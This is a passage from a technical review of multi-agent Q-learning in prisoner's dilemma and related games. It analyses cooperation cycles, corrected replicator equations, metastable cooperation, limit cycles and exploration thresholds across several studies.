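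This explanation has two weaknesses. First, under the law of large numbers, sampling error shrinks gradually as the number of opponents grows, with no threshold. If 5% of the population cooperates, the typical sampling error in that share is about 7 percentage points with 10 opponents, 2 with 100 and 0.7 with 1,000. Second, the missing correlation may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. When cooperation stays close to zero, it hardly varies, so payoffs have little to correlate with.

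Sampling noise could instead matter because it disrupts the timing of agents' switches. With few opponents, two defectors can earn quite different payoffs in the same step, so their estimates do not converge and fewer agents switch together. A threshold would then make sense, because a wave of switching must reach a certain size to sustain itself. Di and colleagues do not test this possibility.

Noise can help cooperation. Geng and colleagues varied the number of interactions that a learner averages before each update in a stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1. Populations that started with defection moved to cooperation faster when the batches were smaller, which makes updates noisier. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma population, full cooperation is stable in a stag hunt, so a population that reaches it by chance can stay there.

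### Equations that predict extinction

Di and colleagues also describe the population with equations. The share of cooperators follows a replicator-type equation, in which estimates take the place of payoffs:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x)[Q(C) − Q(D)]

The constant k sets the speed. The estimates are those of one average cooperator, and they shift towards the current payoffs, quickly for the preferred move and slowly for the other. The payoffs are x for cooperating and bx for defecting, which amounts to setting c = 0.

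When started from the jump, these equations closely match the simulated cycle. The estimate for cooperating rises first, the estimate for defecting slowly overtakes it, and cooperation declines. But where the simulation shows a new jump, the equations predict that cooperators die out. According to an appendix, this happens because b is larger than 1. If the average agent alternates evenly between the two moves, its estimate for defecting is therefore higher on average, and the share of cooperators keeps shrinking.

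The equation cannot produce a jump. At a share of 2% and a gap of 0.01 in favour of cooperating, x changes at a rate of only 0.0002k. In the simulation, the share of cooperators depends on how many agents estimate a higher value for cooperating than for defecting. If thousands of agents have nearly equal estimates for the two actions, a tiny change in those estimates can take the share from 2% to 72% in one step. The assumption of even alternation also fits the disordered period badly, because agents that each cooperated half the time, out of step with one another, would produce a cooperation level of one half.

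Di and colleagues conclude that mean-field theory cannot analyse the return of cooperation, but the evidence supports this only for an equation with one average agent and smoothly changing shares. Zhang and colleagues encountered a similar limit in the snowdrift game when they gave the whole population a single average Q-table.

### The cost of cooperating among defectors

According to the abstract, defection loses its payoff advantage as the cooperation level falls. With these payoffs, the advantage is

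(b − 1)x + c(1 − x)

The advantage of defecting approaches c as cooperation disappears. If c = 0, this limit is zero, so a lone cooperator among defectors earns the same as they do, and the game is on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. If c is larger than b − 1, the advantage grows as cooperation falls.

A substantial c also hinders the return of cooperation. With c = 0.1 and 2.5% cooperators, the payoff for cooperating is −0.07. One trial would lower the agent's estimate for cooperating from 0.038 to −0.017. The payoff for defecting is never below zero, so the agent's estimate for defecting stays higher and it has no reason to join a wave of switching.

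Trials of cooperation yield a positive payoff only if c is below x/(1 − x), which is about 0.026 when the share x is 2.5%. This threshold is only a rough guide, since a jump can start while the share is still higher, or before most agents have tried cooperating again. Di and colleagues report that average cooperation remained well above zero in games with b > 1 and c > 0, so the cycles persist at some positive values of c. They show the results for different values of b and c in a heat map, averaged over 1,000 steps in each of 20 runs, but state no upper limit for c in the text. Their equations and their account of the disordered period cover only c = 0.

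### The same game with one learner at a time

In the prisoner's dilemma population of Zhang and colleagues, where agents learn one at a time, cooperation did not oscillate. Their payoffs become comparable after subtracting 2 and dividing by 4, which gives R = 1 and P = 0. In these units, their run at b = 1.5 has T = 1.375 and S = −0.125. (An ε-greedy agent only compares its estimates, so the change of units affects nothing except the meaning of a starting value of zero.)

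| | Di and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updating | all agents at once | one agent at a time |
| State | none | own last move as initiator |
| Discount factor | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cost c of cooperating among defectors | varies, 0 in the equations | 0.125 |
| Opponents per turn | n, up to everyone | everyone |
| Opponents' moves | include exploration | no exploration |
| Starting estimates | equal to the payoff for mutual defection | below every payoff |
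| Starting behaviour | half cooperate | random states, tied Q-values |
| Cooperation level | all agents in one step | initiators over 10,000 rounds |

Comparing the two results does not show which of the many differences matters. Simultaneous updating is an obvious candidate. When one agent learns at a time, the first defector to try cooperating earns the payoff of a lone cooperator, because the others cannot switch at the same time.

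However, the snowdrift results count against simultaneous updating as a general requirement. In the common units, the game with regular bursts at S = 2.1 has T = 1.25 and c = −0.025, so a lone cooperator earns slightly more than the defectors around it. Learners that update one at a time can therefore produce surges when c is just below zero, and they might also do so when c is zero or just above it. Zhang and colleagues approached c = 0 by raising b towards 2 in their prisoner's dilemma, where c = (2 − b)/4, but the time series they show is for b = 1.5.

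With a discount factor of γ = 0, noise hid any oscillation in the snowdrift game, but Di and colleagues' agents produce large cycles. The two kinds of oscillation may therefore have different causes, although outdated estimates play a part in both.

No published test appears to vary these features one at a time. Doing so would take only a few simulations, such as running the stateless model with one agent learning at a time and everything else unchanged.

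*Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations* (2010) compares synchronous and asynchronous updating among players who are not Q-learners and can treat each opponent differently. Starting from 50% cooperation, cooperation took over with synchronous updating but survived only at the level of the initial mutual cooperation with asynchronous updating. This is because two players who defect against each other can both switch to cooperation only if they update simultaneously. The effect of updating also depends on the learning rule and the game. In spatial snowdrift games, asynchronous updating can raise or lower cooperation, and with some rules it makes almost no difference, according to the review *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics* (2009).

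The role of outdated estimates has better support. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) studies 100 agents who all learn at once by the same stateless rule. The agents choose between three routes. Everyone does best if the population splits evenly between two of them, which gives a travel time of 1.5. The third route is at least as fast for an individual whatever the others do, but if everyone takes it, the travel time is 2. The other routes then also take 2, so a single agent who switches away from the third route loses nothing, just as a lone cooperator loses nothing at c = 0.

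These learners also jump towards the better outcome and then slide back. Carissimo and colleagues let the agents learn about the routes they had not taken, using a second learning rate. The cycles disappeared when this rate equalled the rate for the chosen route, so that no estimate lagged behind. This is good evidence that cycles of this type depend on agents learning only about the moves they make. It does not show whether the cycles also depend on simultaneous updating, because all the agents updated simultaneously throughout.

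### The claim to a fundamental mechanism

More broadly, Di and colleagues claim that memory creates a "coupling relationship" between the individual's strategy and the group's, and that this coupling is the fundamental mechanism by which cooperation emerges. They suggest that direct reciprocity, reputation, kin selection, group selection and environmental feedback can all be traced back to it.

Coupling in this sense cannot be enough, because an individual's payoff depends on what the group does in any well-mixed game. This is also true under the replicator equation, where cooperators die out in the prisoner's dilemma. Memory is not enough either, if it means a running average of past payoffs, because the learners of Zhang and colleagues also have that.

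The other mechanisms on the list also differ from the cycles. Geng and colleagues derived conditions under which Q-learners sustain cooperation through direct reciprocity, reputation or a changing environment. In all three, cooperation becomes more profitable for an agent that values the future enough, so the discount factor must exceed some positive number, which rules out γ = 0. In the cycles, defecting is always more profitable, and agents cooperate only while their estimates are wrong. This contradicts the paper's remark that the best way to maximise individual interests lies in cooperation.

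Every agent in the model has the same learning rate and exploration rate, and it is also unclear how well the cycles would survive if these rates varied. In the route-choice game, Carissimo and colleagues found that a single agent gains by choosing a different learning rate from everyone else. When 99 agents used a rate of 0.6, which was close to the best for the group, the remaining agent did best with a rate of about 0.01. When each designer picks the best rate for their own agent, the population ends up with a mixture of rates and does little or no better than if everyone took the third route.

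*The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma* went online as a preprint in February 2024 and does not appear to have a journal version. Several members of the group had already reported oscillations among learners with memory in *The coupling effect between the environment and strategies* (2023), but that model also has an environment that changes with the agents' behaviour, so it is not a replication of the simpler one.

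## Two learners in the prisoner's dilemma that never settle

Outdated estimates contribute to both kinds of population cycle, but it is hard to trace how one agent's outdated estimate affects another's among 10,000 agents. Goll and colleagues therefore study just two agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. At a high enough discount factor, the pair falls into a permanent oscillation, sometimes after cooperating for two million steps. The standard equation for Q-learning, from 2003, predicts neither the oscillation nor the long cooperation.

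### The pair and its payoffs

The payoffs are R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Both agents are stateless, with Q-values Q_C for cooperating and Q_D for defecting. In every step, they choose at the same time by the Boltzmann rule with τ = 1, then update with α = 0.01. For a single state, the update is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r + γ max Q − Q(a)]

If the other agent cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns 3y on average and defecting earns 1 + 4y, which is 1 + y more.

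The discount factor γ determines whether the agents settle, even though no move changes what happens next and the term γ max Q adds the same amount to the new estimate of either move. Goll and colleagues include it because it is a defining part of Watkins's algorithm, but they accept that this choice is debatable. Several earlier studies set γ to zero.

### The replicator equation for Q-learners

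Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, connected Boltzmann Q-learning to the replicator equation. With two moves, the derivation is short. Let x be an agent's own probability of cooperating. Under Boltzmann choice,

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (Q_C − Q_D)/τ

Now suppose that the agent updates both Q-values at every step. On average, they change at the rates

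dQ_C/dt = α[3y + γ max Q − Q_C]

dQ_D/dt = α[1 + 4y + γ max Q − Q_D]

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the discount term. Expressing the remaining difference, Q_C − Q_D, in terms of x then gives

dx/dt = αx(1 − x)[−(1 + y)/τ − ln(x/(1 − x))]

The first term in the bracket is the payoff difference, as in the replicator equation. The second pushes x towards one half. 't Hoen and Tuyls (2004), in *Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics*, interpret the first term as selection, which favours the move with the higher payoff, and the second as mutation, since exploration also maintains variety.

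For this prisoner's dilemma, the equation has one resting point, where both agents cooperate with probability 0.227. They cooperate only because of the randomness in Boltzmann choice. The probability falls to zero as τ approaches zero and rises towards one half as τ grows. Game theorists call such a point a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses the better move more often but not always, and correctly expects the other to do the same.

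According to this equation, the agents should reach the resting point within a few hundred steps, whatever the discount factor.

### The assumption behind it

A Q-learner updates only the Q-value of the move it has made, so an agent that cooperates 5% of the time updates Q_C about once in 20 steps and Q_D in the other 19. Goll and colleagues point out that the 2003 derivation assumed otherwise without saying so.

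Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls identified the mismatch in 2010 and changed the algorithm rather than the equation. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning multiplies the learning rate by β/π(a), capped at 1, where π(a) is the probability of the move and β is a small constant. With β = 0.01, the agent that cooperates 5% of the time would use a learning rate of 0.002 for cooperating and about 0.0001 for defecting. The rarer updates are larger, so on average both estimates close 0.01% of their remaining distance per step.

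*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) reports a proof that the adjusted algorithm converges in games with two players and two moves. This is a good reason to use it in a program meant to find an equilibrium. But if Q-learning is meant as a model of how people or animals learn, the uneven updates are part of that model, and removing them produces a different one. Goll and colleagues similarly treat complex dynamics as worth studying in a model of real learning but as a defect in a numerical tool.

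Batch learning also fits the old equation. Here the agents keep their probabilities fixed for K rounds, then update the Q-value of each move they made, using its average result. In 2019 Barfuss and colleagues derived equations for infinitely large batches, and later simulations matched them at a K of roughly 1,000 to 10,000, but not at smaller values. A move with probability π occurs at least once in a batch with probability

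1 − (1 − π)^K

A move with a probability of one in a thousand has a 0.1% chance of being played at least once in a batch when K = 1, a 63% chance when K = 1,000 and an almost 100% chance when K = 10,000. Large batches therefore come close to the assumption that every Q-value changes at every update. Geng and colleagues include the chance that a move is played in a batch in their equations for batch learners, where it determines how fast each Q-value changes.

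The flaw was easy to miss because the old equation can predict the right resting points. 't Hoen and Tuyls tested it in a game where two agents do best by choosing different tasks. They started simulated Q-learners from 25 points, and the learners ended where the equation predicted. This is weak evidence for the assumption, because the resting points are the same whether or not the agents update both values.

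The equation is still used. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) approximates learners on random networks in continuous time, but it takes its learning rule from David Leslie and Edmund Collins, who had already used a frequency adjustment in 2005, so its results may not hold for ordinary Q-learners.

### The corrected equation

The correction follows from averaging over a single step. With probability x the agent cooperates, and Q_C moves a fraction α of the way to its fresh estimate. With probability 1 − x the agent defects, and Q_C stays where it is. The average change in Q_C is therefore x times the change that cooperating would cause. The same argument applies to Q_D, with probability 1 − x:

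Q_C → Q_C + αx[3y + γ max Q − Q_C]

Q_D → Q_D + α(1 − x)[1 + 4y + γ max Q − Q_D]

The other agent follows the same two equations with x and y exchanged. Goll and colleagues apply the equations repeatedly, treating each average as the actual next value. Shuyue Hu and colleagues had included update frequencies in a 2022 model of large populations, but only for γ = 0.

The discount term no longer cancels because it now enters the two estimates at different speeds. For example, suppose γ = 0.8 and two learners each face an opponent who always defects. One learner has Q-values of 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and the other has 0 and 1. The gap is 1 for each, so both cooperate with probability 0.27.

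For the first learner, the fresh estimates are 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4 and 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. These equal its current values, so on average the values don't change. For the second learner, the estimates are 0.8 and 1.8, each 0.8 above the current value. The old equation would raise both values equally and leave its behaviour unchanged. Under the corrected equation, Q_D rises by 0.0058 per step and Q_C by only 0.0022, so the second learner cooperates less and less.

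Two learners can therefore have the same probability of cooperating now but different probabilities later. The old equation depends only on the two probabilities of cooperating, but the corrected one depends on all four Q-values.

The resting point is still at 0.227, because each Q-value there equals its fresh estimate and it makes no difference how often the agent updates it. This does not guarantee that the agents reach that point and stay there.

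### Two million steps of apparent cooperation

Goll and colleagues ran the actual algorithm at γ = 0.8 from two starting points with Q-values close to zero.

| Start: chance of cooperating | Start: Q_C and Q_D of agent 1 | Start: Q_C and Q_D of agent 2 | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 and 0.48 | 0, 0 | −0.04, 0.04 | one agent almost always defects; oscillation after about 70,000 steps |
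| 0.90 and 0.70 | 1.1, −1.1 | 0.4, −0.4 | both cooperate for about two million steps, then follow the pattern above |

These are single runs of a random process, so the timings differ from run to run. The corrected equation reproduces both patterns and their approximate timescales.

During the long metastable phase of cooperation, the agents are still learning, but too slowly for their behaviour to change visibly. If both always cooperate, Q_C rises towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Suppose Q_D is still 3, left over from the early steps. With a gap of 12, an agent defects about once in 160,000 steps. When it does, it earns 5, and the estimate of defection's value from that step is 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. This is higher than Q_C, but with α = 0.01 it raises Q_D by only 0.14, which makes the next defection about 15% more likely. Repeating the calculation until the gap closes gives about 1.3 million steps,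 the same order of magnitude as in the run.

The waiting time grows exponentially with the gap because, under Boltzmann choice, the probability of picking the lower-rated move falls exponentially as the gap widens. An ε-greedy agent explores at a fixed rate, so it tries a low-rated move again much sooner.

With higher discount factors, cooperation looks stable for longer. At γ = 0.97, the Q-value of steady mutual cooperation is 100. In one calculation, Goll and colleagues started both agents near the Q-values of the resting point, with a 90% chance of cooperating. The gap between the Q-values of cooperation and defection can then exceed 30, which makes defection rarer than once in ten trillion steps, so no feasible simulation would show that this cooperation is temporary.

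Goll and colleagues also call such cooperation exploitable. Suppose one agent, with Q-values of 15 for cooperation and 3 for defection, keeps learning while a new opponent always defects. Each unrewarded cooperation lowers Q_C by 0.2%, so Q_C takes about 800 rounds to fall to 3. The opponent earns 5 in nearly all of those rounds. The learner responds to the change only through the slow decline of Q_C, whereas a player enforcing an agreement would answer defection with defection.

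The starting Q-values also matter. When Goll and colleagues started them around 25, the value of receiving a payoff of 5 forever, these metastable phases did not occur. This is probably because every move turns out worse than such high estimates predict. The estimate for whichever move the agent makes falls, so it soon tries the other one, and neither estimate goes long without an update. When the Q-values start near zero, the first move to yield a high payoff gains a lead, and the agent may then neglect the other.

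A researcher who records only how often agents cooperate could easily mistake a metastable phase for an equilibrium. Goll and colleagues recommend looking at all the Q-values, since one may still be drifting while behaviour appears constant.

### How each agent falls behind the other

The run that started at 0.50 and 0.48 shows how the oscillation begins. At first all four Q-values rise from around zero. Defecting gives a higher payoff, so Q_D rises faster than Q_C in both agents, and they cooperate less. Agent 2 starts out slightly less cooperative, its cooperation falls slightly faster, and it soon defects almost every time.

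Consider what agent 1 would learn if agent 2 went on defecting forever. Its Q-values would settle at these targets:

defecting: 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

cooperating: 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4

The gap of 1 means that agent 1 cooperates with probability 0.27. This changes the targets of agent 2, which now earns 1 + 4 × 0.27 = 2.08 on average by defecting and 0.81 by cooperating:

defecting: 2.08/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 10.4

cooperating: 0.81 + 0.8 × 10.4 ≈ 9.1

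If both of agent 2's Q-values reached their targets, it would cooperate 22% of the time. But it updates Q_D at nearly every step and rarely updates Q_C. Suppose Q_D has reached 10.4 while Q_C is still at 2. Agent 2 then cooperates about once in 4,400 steps, and each time it does, Q_C rises by about 0.07. At that pace, Q_C takes roughly 75,000 steps to catch up, which is close to the length of the quiet phase in the run.

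Once agent 2 cooperates 22% of the time, agent 1's Q-values are out of date in turn. Agent 1 still has Q_C = 4 and Q_D = 5, but its new estimates are 4.66 for cooperating and 5.88 for defecting. Because agent 1 defects more often than it cooperates, Q_D rises by about 0.0064 per step and Q_C by only 0.0018. The gap between them widens, and agent 1's cooperation collapses.

Agent 2 now faces a defector, so its estimates, still near 9.1 for cooperating (Q_C) and 10.4 for defecting (Q_D), are far too high. Q_D falls faster, again because agent 2 defects more often than it cooperates. On average, Q_D falls by about 0.0084 per step and Q_C by 0.0017. The gap closes, and agent 2 cooperates more just as agent 1 has almost stopped cooperating.

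The agents have swapped roles, and the process starts again with agent 1 as the defector. Later swaps are faster than the first. Each agent learns the right response to the other's earlier behaviour, a difficulty researchers call the moving-target problem.

### Why the resting point loses its hold

The value of γ determines whether the agents spiral into the resting point or away from it. For τ = 1, Goll and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.75, which they found numerically by calculating whether small disturbances grow or shrink under the corrected equation.

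A calculation by hand gives the same threshold. It starts both agents slightly off the resting point, with Q_D too high in agent 1 and too low in agent 2. Agent 2 then cooperates more, which makes defecting more profitable for agent 1 and raises its Q_D further. Meanwhile, agent 1 cooperates less, which makes defecting less profitable for agent 2 and lowers its Q_D further.

Learning works against this feedback by pulling each estimate back towards its target. The pull on Q_D weakens as γ rises, because Q_D is part of its own target. If it is too high by 1, the target is too high by γ, and the remaining error that learning can correct is only 1 − γ. For small disturbances at τ = 1, the corrected equation gives three contributions, in units of α:

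| Effect | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Feedback between the two values of Q_D | +0.54 |
| Pull on Q_D | −0.77(1 − γ) |
| Pull on Q_C | −0.35 |

The disturbance grows if the sum is positive, which happens once γ exceeds about 0.75.

A change of this kind, where a small shift in a parameter alters the long-run behaviour, is called a bifurcation. Below the threshold, the four Q-values spiral inwards until both agents cooperate with probability 0.227. Above it, they spiral outwards towards a closed loop, the limit cycle, and keep going round it. Trajectories that start outside the loop also approach it. This is a supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, where "supercritical" means that the loop attracts nearby trajectories and is small when it first appears. Above a γ of about 0.95, agents that differ from each other move directly away from the resting point instead of spiralling.

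This also explains why a discount factor can matter in a game without states. The future value it adds is the same for both moves, but the more often an agent makes a move, the sooner that value enters the move's estimate. Raising γ makes the common part of the two estimates larger and slower to correct, so differences in timing have more effect on the gap between the estimates. At γ = 0, the simulated learners settled near the resting point, but by different routes than the old equation predicts.

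The threshold also depends on the temperature. The hand calculation gives a threshold of about 0.64 at τ = 0.3 and none at τ = 10, where the agents choose so randomly that a change in one agent's estimates barely affects the other.

### From two agents to a population

Under the corrected equation, two agents with identical starting values never oscillate. Their values stay identical, so any disturbance moves both in the same direction. If both defect too often, each lowers the other's payoff from defecting, which reduces the excess defection at every discount factor.

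Convergence can still be very slow. When both agents start with a 90% chance of cooperating and Q-values near zero, the equation keeps them cooperating for about 40 million steps at γ = 0.8 before they move to the resting point. (The main text of the paper says four billion, but a caption says 40 million, and working through the equation supports the caption.)

Perfect symmetry is unrealistic for an actual pair of learners, because their random moves differ within the first few rounds. Above the threshold, any difference is enough to lead them to the limit cycle. Symmetry is a more serious limitation for a population. If all agents in a well-mixed population are identical and each faces the population average, every agent in effect plays against a copy of itself. An equation for one representative agent therefore predicts convergence.

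Differences between agents do not necessarily restore the oscillation. Suppose three agents follow the same learning rule and meet at random. If one agent's estimate is too high and the other two agents' estimates are too low by the same total amount, its opponents deviate on average by half as much as it does. The feedback in the table falls from 0.54 to 0.27, while the pull on Q_C stays at 0.29. At τ = 1, small disturbances then die out for every γ below 1. The feedback weakens further with more agents and vanishes in a very large population. This calculation leaves out noise and covers only small disturbances, but it suggests that the limit cycle depends on meeting the same opponent every time.

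The alternation of two agents is therefore a poor explanation for the population cycles that Di and colleagues found. In the pair, one agent's cooperation rises as the other's collapses, whereas in the population thousands of agents switch to cooperation together, and at γ = 0. Both models update only the chosen move, but this produces different oscillations in each.

The corrected equation also averages out the randomness of individual moves, so it cannot predict when a particular run will leave a metastable phase. Goll and colleagues suggest adding a noise term to predict these exit times and the average period of the oscillations. They used one payoff matrix throughout and tested only stateless learners.

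Goll's (2026) thesis on the same model, *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective*, also reports metastable cooperation and oscillations in a second type of learner, which remembers the previous round and learns values for combinations of both players' moves. The two-agent results are therefore not confined to learners without memory. The preprint dates from January 2025. A revised abstract credited to Goll and colleagues suggests that there is a later version but does not give a journal.

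The update-frequency correction carries over to populations more readily than the limit cycle does. Geng, Barfuss and Chen use it in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, where their equations for large networks of learners weight each update by the probability of the move.

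## Cooperation that lasts because learners explore too little

Pairs of stateless ε-greedy learners can spend most of their time cooperating, and in simulations they were still doing so after 80,000 steps. This is surprising because, unlike the Boltzmann pair, they never stop trying their lower-valued move, so they should soon learn that defecting gives a higher payoff.

### Two learners and a shared pool

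In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) give two agents two dollars each. An agent cooperates by putting the money into a shared pool and defects by keeping it. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally regardless of who contributed. The payoffs are R = 2g, S = g, T = 2 + g and P = 2. Defecting earns 2 − g more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does.

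The simulations use α = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and all Q-values start above any value possible in the game. The agents learn to defect when g is low. When it is higher, they cooperate most of the time, but at irregular intervals both defect.

The case g = 1.8 shows how the interruptions begin and end. Permanent mutual cooperation would be worth 36 and permanent mutual defection 20. The formula that Banchio and Mantegazza derive puts the Q-values of both moves near 35.1, and from there one step changes them as follows:

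| Agent's move | Other's move | Payoff | Change in the Q-value of the agent's move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3.6 | +0.005 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3.8 | +0.015 |
| Defect | Defect | 2.0 | −0.075 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1.8 | −0.085 |

While both agents cooperate, each explores by defecting about once in 20 steps, and each time its Q-value for defecting rises. Eventually one agent, say Alice, has a higher Q-value for defecting than for cooperating, and she begins to defect regularly. Bob's cooperation now earns only 1.8, so his Q-value for cooperating drops and he starts defecting too. Both then earn 2, and their Q-values for defecting fall quickly. Their Q-values for cooperating hardly change, because they now cooperate only when exploring. Within a few steps cooperating has the higher Q-value again, and both return to it.

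Alice's estimate of the value of cooperating still dates from when Bob cooperated. She rarely learns how little she earns by cooperating with a defector, because the two switch back to cooperation at nearly the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the estimates of two independent learners "spontaneous coupling".

Cooperation needs a large g because g determines how much the Q-value for defecting rises and falls. Compared with mutual cooperation, an agent that defects alone gains 2 − g, and two agents that defect together each lose 2g − 2. At g = 1.8 the gain is 0.2 and the loss is 1.6. At g = 1.05 the gain is 0.95 and the loss is only 0.1, so defecting alone raises the Q-value for defecting a lot and mutual defection barely lowers it.

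Bob defects because his own payoffs fell, and he would do the same if they had fallen for any other reason. Each agent keeps only two numbers and has no record of what the other did, so it cannot retaliate. The cycles only resemble retaliation, in which one player answers a defection by defecting until the other gives in.

### Sliding along the line of equal values

Banchio and Mantegazza analyse the cycles by replacing the random learning process with its average, in the limit of very many, very small updates. Geng and colleagues do the same for the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other agent receives b, where b > c. The payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The shared-pool game is a donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g, plus a fixed 2 for everyone, so both papers reach the same result.

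Both also assume that the two agents start with identical Q-values, which therefore stay identical. A single point on a plane can then represent both agents, with the Q-value for cooperating on one axis and the Q-value for defecting on the other. The two values are equal along the diagonal. On one side of it both agents prefer to cooperate, and on the other both prefer to defect.

Suppose b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, and the pair is on the line at a value of 0.99 per round, meaning (1 − γ)Q = 0.99 for both moves. The average changes per step are then:

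| | Both prefer cooperating | Both prefer defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff for cooperating | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Payoff for defecting | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Change in the Q-value for cooperating | almost 0 | −0.010α |
| Change in the Q-value for defecting | +0.005α | −0.975α |

On the cooperative side of the line, rare but profitable trials of defection slowly raise its value, which moves the pair towards the line. Once the pair has crossed, mutual defection rapidly lowers that value and moves the pair back. The pair therefore zigzags across the line, and as the steps become smaller, the zigzag becomes a smooth slide along it.

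While both agents prefer to cooperate, the Q-value of defecting rises by 0.005α per step relative to that of cooperating. While both prefer to defect, this relative value falls by 0.965α per step, so one step of mutual defection undoes about 195 steps of gain. As a result, the agents prefer to cooperate 99.5% of the time and, with exploration included, cooperate in 99.0% of steps.

The slide stops where the shared value per round equals the agents' average payoff. A value above that average falls because payoffs are lower than expected, and a value below it rises. In the example, the two match at 0.99, just below the payoff of 1 for uninterrupted cooperation. Geng and colleagues call this point a pseudo-equilibrium because neither side's learning rule would settle there on its own.

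### The exploration threshold

The resting place exists only if

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

For b = 2 and c = 1 the threshold is about 0.29. Banchio and Mantegazza had already found it in the form 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which gives 0.67 for g = 1.8. (Two passages in their paper state the condition the wrong way round, but the formal proposition has it right.) Putting other exploration rates into the formula of Geng and colleagues, again with b = 2 and c = 1, gives:

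| Exploration rate ε | Time cooperation is preferred | Cooperative moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.10 | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| 0.20 | 83.1% | 76.5% |
| 0.29 | 56.4% | 54.5% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 15.0% |

With more exploration, agents try defection more often, so defection's Q-value recovers faster after each interruption and they spend more time defecting. This lowers the average payoff and with it the shared value. The payoff from mutual defection is then less far below the shared value, which weakens the push back towards cooperation. Beyond the threshold, the average payoff is below the shared value wherever sliding is possible. The pair of Q-values slides down the line until it leaves on the side where agents defect, and the only remaining cooperation comes from random moves.

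The threshold is high compared with the values of ε used in most studies of Q-learning in games, which are usually 0.1 or less according to Banchio and Mantegazza. At ε = 0.1, the resting place exists whenever b is more than about 1.23 times c.

The discount factor does not appear in the condition. Here it only rescales the Q-values at which the pair settles, whereas for Boltzmann learners it determined whether the pair settled at all.

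### Why starting values matter

Mutual defection is also stable at every exploration rate, so below the threshold the pair can settle into either of two stable states, depending on the starting Q-values. Geng and colleagues derive this for very rare exploration. The examples here use b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.01 and, for simplicity, γ = 0.

Suppose both agents start with a value of 0.3 for cooperating and 0.8 for defecting. They defect, earn almost nothing, and their value for defecting falls. When it drops below 0.3, they switch to cooperating, which now earns 0.99, and their value for cooperating climbs towards 0.99. The value for defecting is still near 0.3 and rises only through exploration. At α = 0.01, the value for defecting takes about 10,000 steps to catch up, and the pair then stays at the resting place on the line.

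If the value for cooperating starts at −0.5 instead, the value for defecting falls to 0.01 and stops there, but it is still higher than the value for cooperating. The agents therefore keep defecting, and their rare attempts to cooperate fail because the other agent is defecting.

A pair that begins by defecting therefore reaches cooperation only if its initial estimate for cooperating is above the value of mutual defection. Banchio and Mantegazza ensure this by starting every Q-value above the highest possible return. Whether starting at zero is high enough depends on how the payoffs are written. The value of mutual defection is 20 in the shared-pool game at γ = 0.9, far above zero, but it is zero in a donation game, where P = 0.

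High starting values had the opposite effect on the Boltzmann pair, preventing the long phases of cooperation, so "optimistic" starts do not favour cooperation under every choice rule.

### When the two agents differ

Identical Q-values are as unrealistic here as they were for the Boltzmann pair. When the Q-values differ, Banchio and Mantegazza find that their averaged equations behave chaotically. They argue that the chaos stays within a bounded region and that its averages over time are similar to those of the symmetric case. The formula for the share of time spent cooperating also fits their simulations reasonably well. Both points support the symmetric result fairly well as a description of averages, at least when the agents start optimistically.

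Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, a paper whose later version has the title *Learned Collusion*, looks at pairs that start badly. The payoffs are R = 2, S = −0.5, T = 2.5 and P = 1. Compte scales the Q-values to payoffs per round and starts them at 0.95 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both agents begin by defecting. This table gives the share of pairs that escaped from mutual defection within 10,000 steps:

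| Learning rate α | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 20% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 92% | 100% |

In the averaged equations, agents never escape mutual defection, because an agent that cooperates alone gets a lower payoff and the equations leave out the chance that both explore and cooperate at the same moment. In the simulations this happens about once in 400 steps at ε = 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.95 and α = 0.5, one such event raises the value for cooperating from its starting level of 0.95 to 1.00, equal to the value for defecting. With α = 0.1 it rises only to 0.96, and later failed attempts to cooperate gradually erase the gain.

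Large updates help a pair find cooperation, but they also help it lose cooperation again, so escaping does not mean that cooperation lasts. When the two agents do equally well, their average payoff in this game is 1 plus the share of steps in which both cooperate. The best average in Compte's table is 1.18, at α = 0.5 and ε = 0.075, so even there the agents cooperated together in only 18% of steps.

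Compte's simulations also show a phase that the symmetric equations leave out. When the agents differ, one usually begins to prefer defection before the other, and a disorganised phase follows, with one-sided cooperation and mutual defection in quick succession. One-sided cooperation makes cooperating look worse to both agents and mutual defection makes it look better, so in time both come close to indifference and may return to cooperation together. But each mutual defection also lowers the Q-values. If the disorder goes on too long, they fall to about 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Mutual defection then gives the agents what they expect, so it no longer makes cooperating look better, and they stay stuck in it.

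### What survives as exploration fades

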